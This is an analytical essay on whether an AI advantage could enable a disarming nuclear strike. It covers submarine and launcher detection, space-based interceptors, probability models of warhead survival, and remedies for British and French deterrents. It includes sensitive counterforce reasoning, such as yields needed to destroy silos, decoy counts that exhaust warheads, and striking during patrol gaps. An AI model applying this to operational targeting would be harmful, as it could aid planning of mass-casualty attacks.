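Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green examined this tracking in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) and found that the Soviet Union had been slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how they patrolled. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, summarised their work in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the American advantage was brief and never great enough for a disarming strike.

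Critics doubted that such models accurately predicted what would happen in a war. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 examples from the Cold War and thought that most published estimates of American losses in a Soviet attack were greatly exaggerated, because analysts had oversimplified and paid too little attention to how reliably missiles would work when a country fired hundreds at once. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. This objection matters for Britain and France, which have no silos, because a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target is of little use to an attacker that does not know where the target is.

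An AI lead could help an attacker analyse the data it already collects, and armed forces can begin doing this at once. It could also help engineers design and build the sensors, drones and interceptors the attacker still lacks, but the pace of manufacturing and rocket launches would limit how quickly these could be deployed.

### Submarines at sea

AI software can combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that human analysts would miss. However, a sensor has to pick up the trace first, and seawater blocks radar and most light. Sound travels furthest, but modern submarines are very quiet and the oceans are getting noisier. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

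Pimpale reviews the main alternatives to passive listening:

| Method | Rough reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo | 50–100 km | Reveals the searcher's position |
| Magnetic sensors | A few hundred metres; 6 km for a Chinese design from 2017 | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Radar satellites that look for wakes | Global | Work best on shallow or fast submarines; cannot see under ice |
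| Laser satellites | Global, to a depth of about 200 metres | Cannot see through cloud or ice |

Detection range matters because the search area is so large. If each active sonar covered a circle with a radius of 75 km, an attacker would need about 570 of them to cover an area of ocean the size of Canada. If the attacker used magnetic sensors with a range of 6 km, it would need about 88,000. Both numbers assume no gaps or overlap.

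Satellites could search much larger areas, but they would probably catch only glimpses of submarines. Pimpale thinks an attacker would need underwater drones to follow a submarine continuously after finding it. AI could help the drones navigate and make decisions on their own. It would help less with their power supply, since quiet drones run out of power quickly and diesel engines are noisy. He does not consider any of these methods decisive alone, but estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could combine them into a working surveillance system in two to four years.

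Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study is among the most detailed recent public work on submarine detection, concluded nearly the opposite. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Stefanick considers how both submarines and the forces hunting them would use new technology, and thinks submarines have more to gain from it. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right, but argues that a large AI lead would give one side many years of progress before the other could respond.

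A submarine is easiest to start following as it leaves port, and Britain and France each have only one missile submarine base. An enemy knows where to station its drones, but the British and French navies also know where to look for them. Soviet submarines used to deliberately pass friendly ships or sensors to expose anything following them. A submarine can also go deeper, move more slowly or release a decoy that plays recordings of the submarine's sound.

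### Mobile launchers and fixed sites

Trucks are easier to find than submarines, and commercial radar satellites can already image them while they move. According to Pimpale, radar satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and the United States plans to start launching a constellation for continuous coverage in 2028. He thinks the United States could build one today without any AI advantage.

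More frequent coverage greatly reduces the area an attacker would have to bombard. A truck moving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres.

AI can sort through satellite images faster than human analysts, but launchers are so rare that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that software identifies almost every launcher but also mistakes one lorry in a hundred for one. Among 100,000 lorries, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, while China has only 104 DF-31A and DF-31AG launchers. Satellites could avoid much of this problem by following each launcher continuously from its garrison, so more satellites might help more than better software for this task.

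China would have cheap ways to respond. It could cover roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, and send out decoy trucks. Pimpale thinks a country could do this within months. If China had nine decoys for every DF-31A and DF-31AG launcher, an attacker that could not tell decoys from launchers would need 2,080 warheads to aim two at each vehicle, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

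An attacker might then use satellites that detect exhaust fumes, and China might respond by sealing and ventilating its tunnels. Each round would make hiding the launchers more expensive and leave them less mobile. Pimpale compares the result to the shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Some launchers would probably survive, but China would no longer have a cheap force that could use ordinary roads.

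None of this protects launchers that are still in their garrisons. An attacker does not need AI to find those or any other fixed target, although AI might make its missiles more accurate. Pimpale reports that a five-kiloton weapon would be enough to destroy a silo if half of the attacker's warheads landed within 50 metres of it, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough if half landed within 10 to 15 metres.

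Smaller explosions would kill fewer people. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and 2.2 million to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the total to tens of thousands, which might make an attacker less reluctant to strike. Even against such accurate weapons, the defender could still save its silo-based missiles by launching them on warning.

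### Interceptors and Golden Dome

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Li and Wu's figure of 64 includes 20 that the United States plans to add. Firing four at each warhead, as they assumed, would give about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, again assuming that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. But the 44 would run out after 11 warheads, and one British submarine carries about 40.

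These interceptors meet warheads in space, where light decoys can travel alongside them. AI might become better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on enemy decoys. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that rivals have strong reason to hide this data and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

A defender can avoid decoys and destroy all of a missile's warheads at once by hitting it in the first three to five minutes, while its engine is still burning. Interceptors on land, at sea or in aircraft could not reach the missile in time from safe positions, according to *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, a talk to the American Physical Society. Interceptors would therefore have to be stationed in orbit. But satellites in low orbit are constantly moving, so only a few would be close enough to any one launch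 site at a given moment.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, estimated how many interceptors the United States would need, as SpacePolicyOnline reports in *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a figure for a single North Korean missile.

| Estimate | Missiles to engage | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile |
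|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 10 launched almost together | 7,800 | 780 |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | 1 North Korean Hwasong-18 | More than 1,600 | More than 1,600 |
| Pimpale | 10 launched from one place | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Assumptions about the missile explain part of the difference. In a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) found that how long a missile's engine burns is a key factor in the size and cost of a constellation. If a missile burns out sooner, fewer interceptors can reach it in time.

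A British submarine can carry 16 missiles, and Pimpale estimates that it could fire about one a minute. At the rates in the table, an attacker would need between 12,500 and 160,000 interceptors in orbit to engage all 16. Chinese truck-mounted missiles are easier for such a system to engage because each truck carries only one. If the trucks are far apart, different interceptors will be within reach of each.

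None of these interceptors is in orbit yet. The United States is developing them as part of Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump announced in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that 12 contractors have passed ground tests and that flight tests will begin in 2027. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that its priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Defending against such attacks is a much smaller task than stopping all Russian or Chinese missiles, but it is closer to stopping what remains of a small arsenal after a first strike.

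The Pentagon aims to give Golden Dome an initial capability by summer 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and to complete it in 2035. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon has committed all of the nearly $25 billion that Congress provided in 2025, but money for 2027 is in dispute. Guetlein puts the cost of the whole programme at $185 billion, while the CBO estimates $1.2 trillion for a system that would meet all of Trump's original aims.

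The orbiting interceptors may never enter production. Guetlein told Congress that the Pentagon would not build those meant to hit missiles in their first minutes of flight if it could not do so affordably (Defense One, 2026). A former defence official has also warned that Golden Dome may not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026).

### Whether cheap engineering could reverse the cost advantage

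Attackers have usually had the advantage over missile defences because stopping a missile costs more than building one, a comparison analysts call the cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the other side still paid $1 million for each missile, building more interceptors would become the better investment.

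He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI progress continues at about its recent pace. Either the United States or China is well ahead of the other, and the leading country's engineers leave most design, software and paperwork to AI. He does not assume better robots. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires, with missile defence taking three to five. AI already does a large share of software work, so that part of the forecast may come true early. The dates depend more on how well AI can design hardware and speed up manufacturing.

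His evidence on costs comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, production would cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach the tenfold cut he expects, production costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

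Pimpale argues that much of the production cost is engineering work too. A device that helps a satellite determine which way it is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he names mass production as the greatest technical uncertainty, because much of what factory workers know is not written down where AI could learn it.

Pimpale's estimate for orbiting interceptors is even more optimistic. He thinks 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, with each costing $100,000 to build and $100,000 to launch. The CBO's average is $22 million per satellite, about 110 times as much. More of this gap comes from his starting price than from AI. He starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for orbiting interceptors that never reached production. That estimate is between $0.9 million and $1.5 million per interceptor in today's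 money, and he expects AI and mass production to cut it about tenfold. He also assumes that SpaceX's Starship rocket will reduce launch costs from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100.

If AI cut the price of interceptors to a tenth of what the CBO estimates they cost today, 100,000 of them would cost $220 billion. The CBO expects each satellite to last five years, so replacing them would cost another $44 billion a year. A superpower could afford this, but it would be a major national project.

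Even without AI, the cost of interceptors might not protect Britain. The CBO puts the cost of orbiting interceptors at $743 billion over 20 years, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Scaling the system up to counter 16 missiles instead of 10 would bring this to about $60 billion a year, and the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. Britain could force an attacker to roughly double the system by having two submarines fire from the same area. That would be much cheaper for Britain than for the attacker, but the submarines would be easier to find together. If they fired from opposite sides of the Atlantic instead, the attacker could use largely different satellites against each.

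### Deception, timing and the defender's own AI

Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a potential "fog of war machine". A defender could use AI to make decoys move like real launchers, or to work out which false signals would mislead an enemy's software. The attacker would have to recognise every real weapon, because the defender would succeed if the attacker overlooked even one submarine.

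An attacker can practise against its own submarines and trucks, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack on the enemy, so it might find out that it had been deceived only after it struck. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. She and Winter-Levy, who also made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence.

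They emphasise that the attacker has to hit everything at nearly the same time. If it sinks a submarine an hour before attacking the silos, the defender has an hour to fire. Attacks on command networks might give the attacker some time, but would also warn the defender. Pimpale agrees that coordination is difficult, and calls it the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning. The attacker would need months of preparation, and a single leak could lead the defender to disperse its forces.

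This argument is stronger for China than for Britain. An attacker would have to coordinate strikes on hundreds of Chinese silos and trucks, as well as submarines, bombers and warhead stores. Against Britain, it might have to find only one or two submarines at sea and strike a few sites on land. Many of the reasons to think a disarming strike is impossible come from studies of the superpowers, and they are weaker for a force that depends on one boat.

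Construction takes time, and other states would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that size, China would match the AI the United States had when it started building long before a programme of two to five years was finished. He thinks the lead could grow, because better AI helps develop the next generation. A seven-month lead in AI could also become a longer lead in weapons if the leader had better factories, though he thinks China has the stronger industry.

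The defender could also use AI to look for weaknesses in its own patrols, protect its networks and run underwater sensors that detect enemy drones. Britain and France have smaller AI industries than China, but if China were the attacker, the United States might supply them with AI at least as good as China's.

How quickly a defender can respond also depends on the weapon. China could put nets over roads and build decoys within months, faster than an attacker could launch many new satellites. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years to build even with very advanced AI, longer than he estimates it would take to find submarines. Britain and France could change how they patrol much sooner, but only with the submarines they already have.

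### Which weapons are most exposed

The weapons most exposed today are those whose locations an attacker already knows. AI matters more for weapons that move or hide.

| Weapons | Exposure to a surprise attack today | What an AI lead could change |
|---|---|---|
| British and French submarines in port | High | Little, because the attacker already knows where they are |
| French nuclear aircraft | High at their usual bases, lower if dispersed | Faster tracking after they disperse |
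| Chinese silos and stored warheads | High, unless silo missiles launch on warning | More accurate strikes with smaller warheads |
| Chinese truck-mounted missiles | High in garrisons, much lower once dispersed | Continuous tracking, if decoys and tunnels do not defeat it |
| Chinese submarines at sea | Moderate: noisy, but in waters that China can defend | More exact positions within a known area |
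| British and French submarines at sea | Apparently low | Possible detection, and interception of their missiles |

There is strong evidence that fixed sites can be found. There is good reason to think that satellites will soon be able to follow trucks in the open, but much less reason to think that they could find trucks that a country is determined to hide. A cheap defence against a few dozen surviving warheads is plausible, and the first flight tests in 2027 should show more about whether the interceptors work and what they would cost.

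We should be least confident about submarines at sea, because Pimpale's estimate of two to four years and Stefanick's of 20 years or more are both forecasts, and navies keep the relevant measurements secret. The Cold War also shows that a navy can follow its rival's submarines without the public knowing.

If an attacker learned to find every submarine at sea, China would still have almost nine-tenths of its warheads, though many would be vulnerable in other ways. France would have the 50 on its aircraft, and Britain would have none it could count on.

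## The arithmetic of surviving and arriving warheads

An attacker that could destroy any given missile launcher 99 times out of 100 would still probably face retaliation from a country with 100 launchers, because it would have to destroy every one. The odds are very different when 40 warheads share a submarine, as Britain's do, or when one hidden fault could make the whole attack fail.

The destruction and interception rates below are illustrations, not estimates of what any attacker can do. Whether an AI lead could produce such rates is uncertain, especially against submarines. The calculations also assume that the defender orders retaliation and that its weapons work, so the real chances of a warhead arriving would be somewhat lower.

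### Launchers that survive or fail separately

Suppose a country has N launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability k. If the outcomes are independent, then

expected survivors = N × (1 − k)

chance that none survives = k^N

For a force of 100 launchers, this gives:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
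|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it is almost certain to miss at least one. Raising that chance to 99 per cent cuts the expected number of survivors by four-fifths but still leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher escapes. The attacker needs about 99.9 per cent against each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

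When k is high, the chance of no survivors is close to e^(−m), where m is the expected number of survivors. An attacker that wants to be 90 per cent sure of destroying everything must therefore reduce m to about 0.1. This requires a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher if there are ten, and a 99.9 per cent chance for each of the 104 trucks that carry China's DF-31A and DF-31AG missiles.

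The attacker would not know k exactly. Suppose its planners believe k is 99.9 per cent but admit a one-in-ten chance that it is 95 per cent. Their estimate of the risk that at least one of 100 launchers survives should then rise from about 10 to about 19 per cent. A modest doubt has a large effect because it applies to all 100 launchers at once. Similar doubts led Leitenberg to distrust Cold War estimates and prompted the later advice to use ranges in Wu's model of China.

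### Forty warheads in one place

Suppose a country puts 40 warheads on one submarine, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking it before it fires. On average four warheads survive, the same number as if they were on 40 separate launchers and each had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed. But on the submarine either all 40 warheads survive or none do, whereas any number of the separate launchers could survive.

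| | One submarine with 40 warheads | 40 launchers with one warhead each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surviving warheads | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that none survives | 90% | 1.5% |
| Chance that between one and eight survive | 0% | 97% |
| Chance that all 40 survive | 10% | Practically zero |

The attacker can be almost sure that some of the launchers will survive, and almost as sure that only a few will. Against the submarine, it will probably suffer no retaliation, but it has a one-in-ten chance of facing every warhead on board. Which force would deter more depends on the attacker's stake and tolerance for risk.

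### Why Britain counts on one boat

Britain plans its deterrent around the one submarine it promises to keep at sea. In its 2015 defence review, the government judged that it needed four boats to be assured that at least one would always be at sea undetected. The boat on patrol would carry 40 warheads on no more than eight missiles, although it has tubes for 16. Outside estimates still use these figures.

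Keeping one submarine at sea takes four, because the boats need overhauls, repairs and time to train their crews. The Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013), which compared Trident with other ways of delivering British warheads, examined whether three would be enough. Its classified modelling suggested that over 20 years, a fleet of three would risk several unplanned breaks in patrols and would need regular planned ones. Britain had not had a break with four boats.

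If the British government saw a crisis coming, it could also send its second and third submarines to sea, according to Kristensen and Korda, though probably not the fourth. But Pimpale thinks the most technically feasible disarming strike would come without warning in peacetime, when Britain would have no reason to send the extra submarines.

Keeping even one boat at sea has become difficult. HMS *Vengeance* left on 12 April 2026 and returned on 15 November after a record 217 days submerged (Altman and Newdick, *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*, 2026). The patrol ran at least a week longer than planned because its relief boat developed a fault and had to return to base. Singsit (2026), in *UK Trident submarine completes record 217-day patrol amid fleet strain*, describes the patrol as far longer than the force was originally designed for. The previous record, set in March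 2025, also followed delays in preparing the relief boat. By then, each of the last eight patrols had lasted more than five months, according to Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025).

If the relief boat had failed again and *Vengeance* had been forced to come home, Britain would have had no boat at sea. Even if the gap lasted only a week, about 2 per cent of the year, an attacker that noticed it could strike then. With all four boats in port, the attacker would not need to find a submarine at sea.

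France follows the same practice. It has kept at least one submarine on patrol since 1972, and the boat in overhaul carries no missiles, according to SIPRI. The other two can sail quickly (Schell and Kristensen, *French nuclear forces*). *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nearly all French warheads are with operational forces or available at short notice, so France should be able to arm those boats. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, France reportedly had three boats at sea together for the first time in about 30 years (TWZ, *France Has Increased Its Ballistic Missile Submarine Patrols*).

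French patrols have historically been much shorter than recent British ones. Army Recognition's *French Navy Celebrates its 500th SSBN Deterrent Patrol* gives a total of about 37,240 days for the 500 patrols up to the summer of 2018, or about 74 days each. That total means France had slightly more than two boats at sea on an average day. This daily average includes the later Cold War, when more boats went out, so it does not describe the present. For a surprise attack today, France should count on having one boat at sea, with about 80 warheads.

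### Getting past the interceptors

A submarine that survives still has to get its warheads through the attacker's defences. If the submarine survives with probability s, carries W warheads, and defences stop each warhead independently with probability t, the chance that at least one arrives is

p = s × (1 − t^W)

This is the p in Gallois's inequality. For a submarine with 40 warheads and a 10 per cent chance of survival, it gives:

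| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that at least one arrives if the boat survives | Overall chance that at least one arrives | Average number arriving if the boat survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10% | 4 |
| 99% | 33% | 3% | 0.4 |

Defences that stop nine warheads out of ten greatly reduce the damage but hardly change the chance of retaliation, because some of the 40 will almost certainly get through if the submarine fires. If the defences stop 99 per cent, probably none will arrive.

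A British boat with 40 warheads on eight missiles presents only eight targets to interceptors that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. If the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile, the overall chance that at least one gets through falls to about 6 per cent, and at 99 per cent it falls below 1 per cent. Spreading the same 40 warheads over all 16 tubes would raise these chances to about 8 and 1.5 per cent.

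A defence can fire several interceptors at each warhead, but this helps only if it has found the warhead in the first place. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates the two steps. If T is the chance that the defence detects, tracks and correctly identifies a warhead, and each of n interceptors has an independent chance a of hitting it, the chance of stopping that warhead is

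t = T × [1 − (1 − a)^n]

Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, the rate given earlier for today's American ground-based interceptors, and T is 95 per cent. Firing one interceptor stops the warhead 52 per cent of the time, firing four stops it 91 per cent, and firing eight stops it just under 95 per cent. Firing more cannot raise the rate above 95 per cent.

This limit becomes severe when the defence has to stop every warhead. Wilkening considers a defence that aims for an 80 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. It cannot reach that probability if T is below 97.8 per cent, however many interceptors it fires. Against the 40 warheads on a British submarine, the minimum T rises to 99.4 per cent.

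Two layers of defence can perform much better than one if they have separate sensors. In Wilkening's example, each layer stops 97 per cent of warheads. Together they stop about 99.9 per cent, enough for a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100. He warns that the calculation assumes the layers almost never fail for the same reason, and that there are few ways to test this in realistic wartime conditions.

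American Patriot interceptors apparently performed far worse in the 1991 Gulf War than their designers had expected. Wilkening puts their success rate at between 9 and 25 per cent, and possibly lower. Iraq's badly built missiles broke up and swerved as they fell, which unintentionally had the same effect as decoys and deliberate manoeuvres. If each interceptor's chance of stopping a warhead fell from 80 to 25 per cent, the chance that four interceptors would stop it would fall from 99.8 to 68 per cent.

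### Failures that affect everything at once

Most of these calculations assume that each weapon survives or fails independently. But one fault or discovery can defeat many weapons or defences together, in a common-mode failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* gives an example from American missile defence. An interceptor failed in a test, reportedly because of its battery, and the agency in charge said it would fix all its interceptors. Earlier tests had not revealed the fault because they put less stress on the system. If the agency had not found it, firing four interceptors at a warhead in similar conditions might have been little better than firing one.

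Whether a defence's failures share a cause can matter more than how often they happen. A defence with a 5 per cent chance of missing each of 40 warheads lets through two on average, whether or not the misses are independent. If they are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one warhead arrives. If they all have the same cause, there is a 95 per cent chance that none arrives and a 5 per cent chance that all 40 do. Wilkening's model allows for a failure that affects every interceptor fired at one warhead, but it treats the warheads as independent, so it does not account for a fault that lets through a whole salvo.

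An attacker also has to worry about its tracking and its defences failing together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of this, and that at least one warhead arrives whenever it happens. If p is the chance of arrival when there is no shared failure, the overall chance is

0.05 + 0.95 × p

| Chance of arrival without a shared failure | Chance of arrival with a 5% risk of shared failure |
|---|---|
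| 10% | 14% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |

Improving the attacker's estimated rates cannot bring the chance of retaliation below about 5 per cent. The attacker can reduce it further only by becoming more certain that its systems will not fail together, and better interceptors of the same kind will not provide that certainty.

If the attacker's tracking and defences each had a 5 per cent chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, both would fail in only one attack in 400 on average. Both are more likely to fail together if they depend on the same satellites, communications or AI software. An attacker with an advantage in AI might well build them to share these, because a single system that follows submarines, trucks and missiles would be faster and cheaper than several separate ones. The defender would then need to deceive or disable only that system.

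Testing could lower the risk but could not easily show that it was small. A system with a hidden 5 per cent failure rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 59 full trials in a row.

The attacking missiles can share faults too. Leitenberg's list of limits on counterforce includes bias, a consistent aiming error that shifts many warheads in the same direction, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another. A second warhead aimed at the same silo adds nothing if it would miss for the same reason as the first.

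### How one discovery could doom every boat

Common-mode failure can also help the attacker. If Britain had two submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one survived. But boats of the same class have similar hulls and machinery and leave from the same base, so a new way of finding one might work on all of them.

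Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker has a method that finds every boat, and that without it the attacker finds each boat half the time. The chance of finding any given boat is still 90 per cent, but adding boats now helps much less, because the method would find those too.

| Boats at sea | Chance that at least one survives, if detections are independent | Chance that at least one survives, with an 80% chance of a method that finds them all |
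|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |

In the right-hand column, the chance of survival cannot exceed 20 per cent, even with a hundred boats. If the whole 90 per cent came from a method that always worked, extra boats would not raise the chance of survival above 10 per cent.

Long patrols could create a smaller weakness of this kind. According to Altman and Newdick, *Vengeance* came home without many of the tiles that absorb sonar and muffle its noise, as is typical after a long deployment. If every British boat now spends half a year at sea, they may all become somewhat easier to detect towards the end of a patrol. Nobody outside the navy knows how much easier.

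The defender's own weapons can share faults as well. Darby, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, warned that ageing could make many American nuclear weapons fail for the same reason, whereas the accepted limits on their reliability assumed that each failed independently. All the warheads on a British submarine fly on the same type of missile. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a shared fault would disable all of those missiles, Britain's chance of retaliating could not exceed 95 per cent. This risk would matter much less than the risk of losing the submarine, but adding more missiles of the same type, or more submarines carrying them, would not reduce it.

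### Comparing the remedies

A small state could respond by putting more warheads on each boat, sending out a second boat, spreading its weapons across separate truck-mounted launchers or adding decoys. The table compares these measures, assuming the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each boat or truck, independently of the others. In the decoy case, the attacker has enough interceptors to fire three at each warhead if there are no decoys. With two convincing decoys accompanying each warhead, it can fire only one at each object.

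| Force | Chance that at least one warhead arrives if defences stop 90% | Chance if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One boat, 40 warheads | 10% | 3% |
| One boat, 80 warheads | 10% | 6% |
| One boat, 40 warheads and 80 decoys | 10% | 10% |
| Two boats, 20 warheads each | 17% | 4% |
| Two boats, 40 warheads each | 19% | 7% |
| 40 trucks, one warhead each | 33% | 4% |

The 90 and 99 per cent in the column headings are the stopping rates without decoys. With decoys, the rates fall to about 54 and 78 per cent, because the attacker has to fire at the decoys as well as the warheads.

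Putting more warheads on the same boat helps only against very good defences, and Britain would run short of warheads. Putting 80 on each of its three available boats would take 240, more than the 225 it is thought to have.

Decoys work better than extra warheads here and need no nuclear material. In Wilkening's example, ten warheads carry two good decoys each, and a defence with 100 interceptors does no better against them than one with 33 interceptors would if there were no decoys. The attacker could set its software to ignore anything that looked doubtful, but the software would then ignore some real warheads too. If it mistook just 1 per cent of warheads for decoys, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one of 40 would get through without being fired at.

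But decoys are also vulnerable to common-mode failure, because an attacker that learned to recognise one could probably recognise every decoy of the same design. Wilkening also notes that Britain and the United States took years to develop countermeasures they trusted against Moscow's relatively simple radars.

A second boat is the better remedy if the main danger is submarine hunting. Even splitting the existing 40 warheads between two boats raises the chance of retaliation from 10 to 17 per cent when defences stop 90 per cent of warheads. When defences stop 99 per cent, splitting them barely helps, because each boat fires so few warheads that even one is unlikely to get through.

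The navy already struggles to relieve the one boat on patrol, so keeping two out would be hard. The analyst William Alberque told Altman and Newdick that Britain needs at least one more submarine. The current boats entered service between 27 and 33 years ago, and their replacements will not arrive until the early 2030s. Sending out a second boat only in a crisis would be cheaper, but the Cabinet Office's review warned that an opponent might read any change in readiness as a sign of hostile intent, and that a government might hold back for that reason.

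If an attacker feared that France would retaliate for an attack on Britain, the French submarine on patrol would act as a second boat. It has a different design and sails from a different base, so one discovery is less likely to expose both.

Separate launchers do best in the table when defences are leaky, because the attacker has to find 40 targets instead of one. China already has many such launchers, but Britain would have to develop them from scratch. The Cabinet Office's review rejected truck-mounted missiles because Britain had never operated them, developing them would be risky and expensive, and they would be hard to protect and move around the country. It also modelled two silo bases with 12 missile tubes each. An attacker would know where both were, so Britain might have to launch the missiles on warning to avoid losing them.

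Putting cruise missiles on aircraft or attack submarines would also disperse the force. The review estimated that if Britain had started in 2016, it would have needed until about 2040 to produce a suitable warhead and fit it to a missile. Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead would need only two to five years to build a disarming force.

The review considered these weapons mainly as replacements for Trident and judged them more vulnerable than submarines. They look more useful as additions to Trident. If Britain had a second force with the same 10 per cent chance of survival as its submarine but a completely different way of hiding, the chance that at least one survived would be 19 per cent. A breakthrough in submarine detection would also not threaten both. France gets some of this benefit from its nuclear aircraft, provided they are not all at their usual bases when an attack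 comes.

### How many launchers are enough

For a dispersed force, the odds of survival and interception combine into a single number, q, the chance that a given launcher lands a weapon on its target. With N independent single-warhead launchers, the chance that at least one weapon arrives is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is small, a country needs about 0.105 / q launchers for a 10 per cent chance that at least one weapon arrives.

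If an attacker destroys 95 per cent of launchers and stops 90 per cent of the warheads from the rest, q is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The defender then needs about 21 launchers for a 10 per cent chance that at least one weapon arrives. If the attacker raises both rates to 99 per cent, q falls to 0.01 per cent and the defender needs about 1,050 launchers, 50 times as many, for the same chance.

China's 104 DF-31A and DF-31AG trucks would have about a 41 per cent chance of landing at least one weapon in the first case and a 1 per cent chance in the second. Other Chinese weapons would raise both chances. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the attacker's tracking and defences would fail together, the trucks' chance in the second case would rise to about 6 per cent. Without that chance of joint failure, China would need more than 500 additional trucks to reach the same figure.

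## How many nuclear strikes stronger states have been willing to risk

A 6 or 41 per cent chance that a warhead will arrive deters an attacker only if the attacker is unwilling to run that risk. Some Cold War writers thought the loss of one city would be too much for a nuclear power to accept, while others thought a superpower could bear tens of millions of deaths. In 1962, 1963–64, 1969, 1994 and 2017, the United States or the Soviet Union considered or threatened an attack on a weaker opponent's nuclear weapons or the plants that made them, but each time it did not attack.

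### One city or thirty million people

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set the lowest threshold. In a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that real political leaders would recognise in advance that a decision bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder. Ten bombs on ten cities, he wrote, would be a disaster beyond history, and a hundred on a hundred cities were unthinkable. He was criticising analysts who set "acceptable" damage at tens of millions of lives.

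The best known of those analysts was Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn used government data on the effects of nuclear weapons to argue that "disasters come in very different sizes", as the Hoover Institution summarises it. In one table, he estimated that the economy would take a year to recover after 2 million American deaths and a century after 160 million. He also asked Americans what losses the United States should accept to keep its promise to retaliate if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most gave a figure between 10 and 60 million American deaths.

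A third view was based on the Soviet Union's deaths in the Second World War. Quinlan cited them to argue for a demanding British standard, and the American historian Richard Pipes made a similar argument in *Commentary* magazine in 1977. The Soviet Union had lost 20 million of its 170 million people and come out of the war stronger. Pipes thought that, allowing for population growth, it could lose 30 million and be no worse off than in 1945.

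| Writer | Loss | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bundy, 1969 | One bomb on one city | A loss that leaders would not choose |
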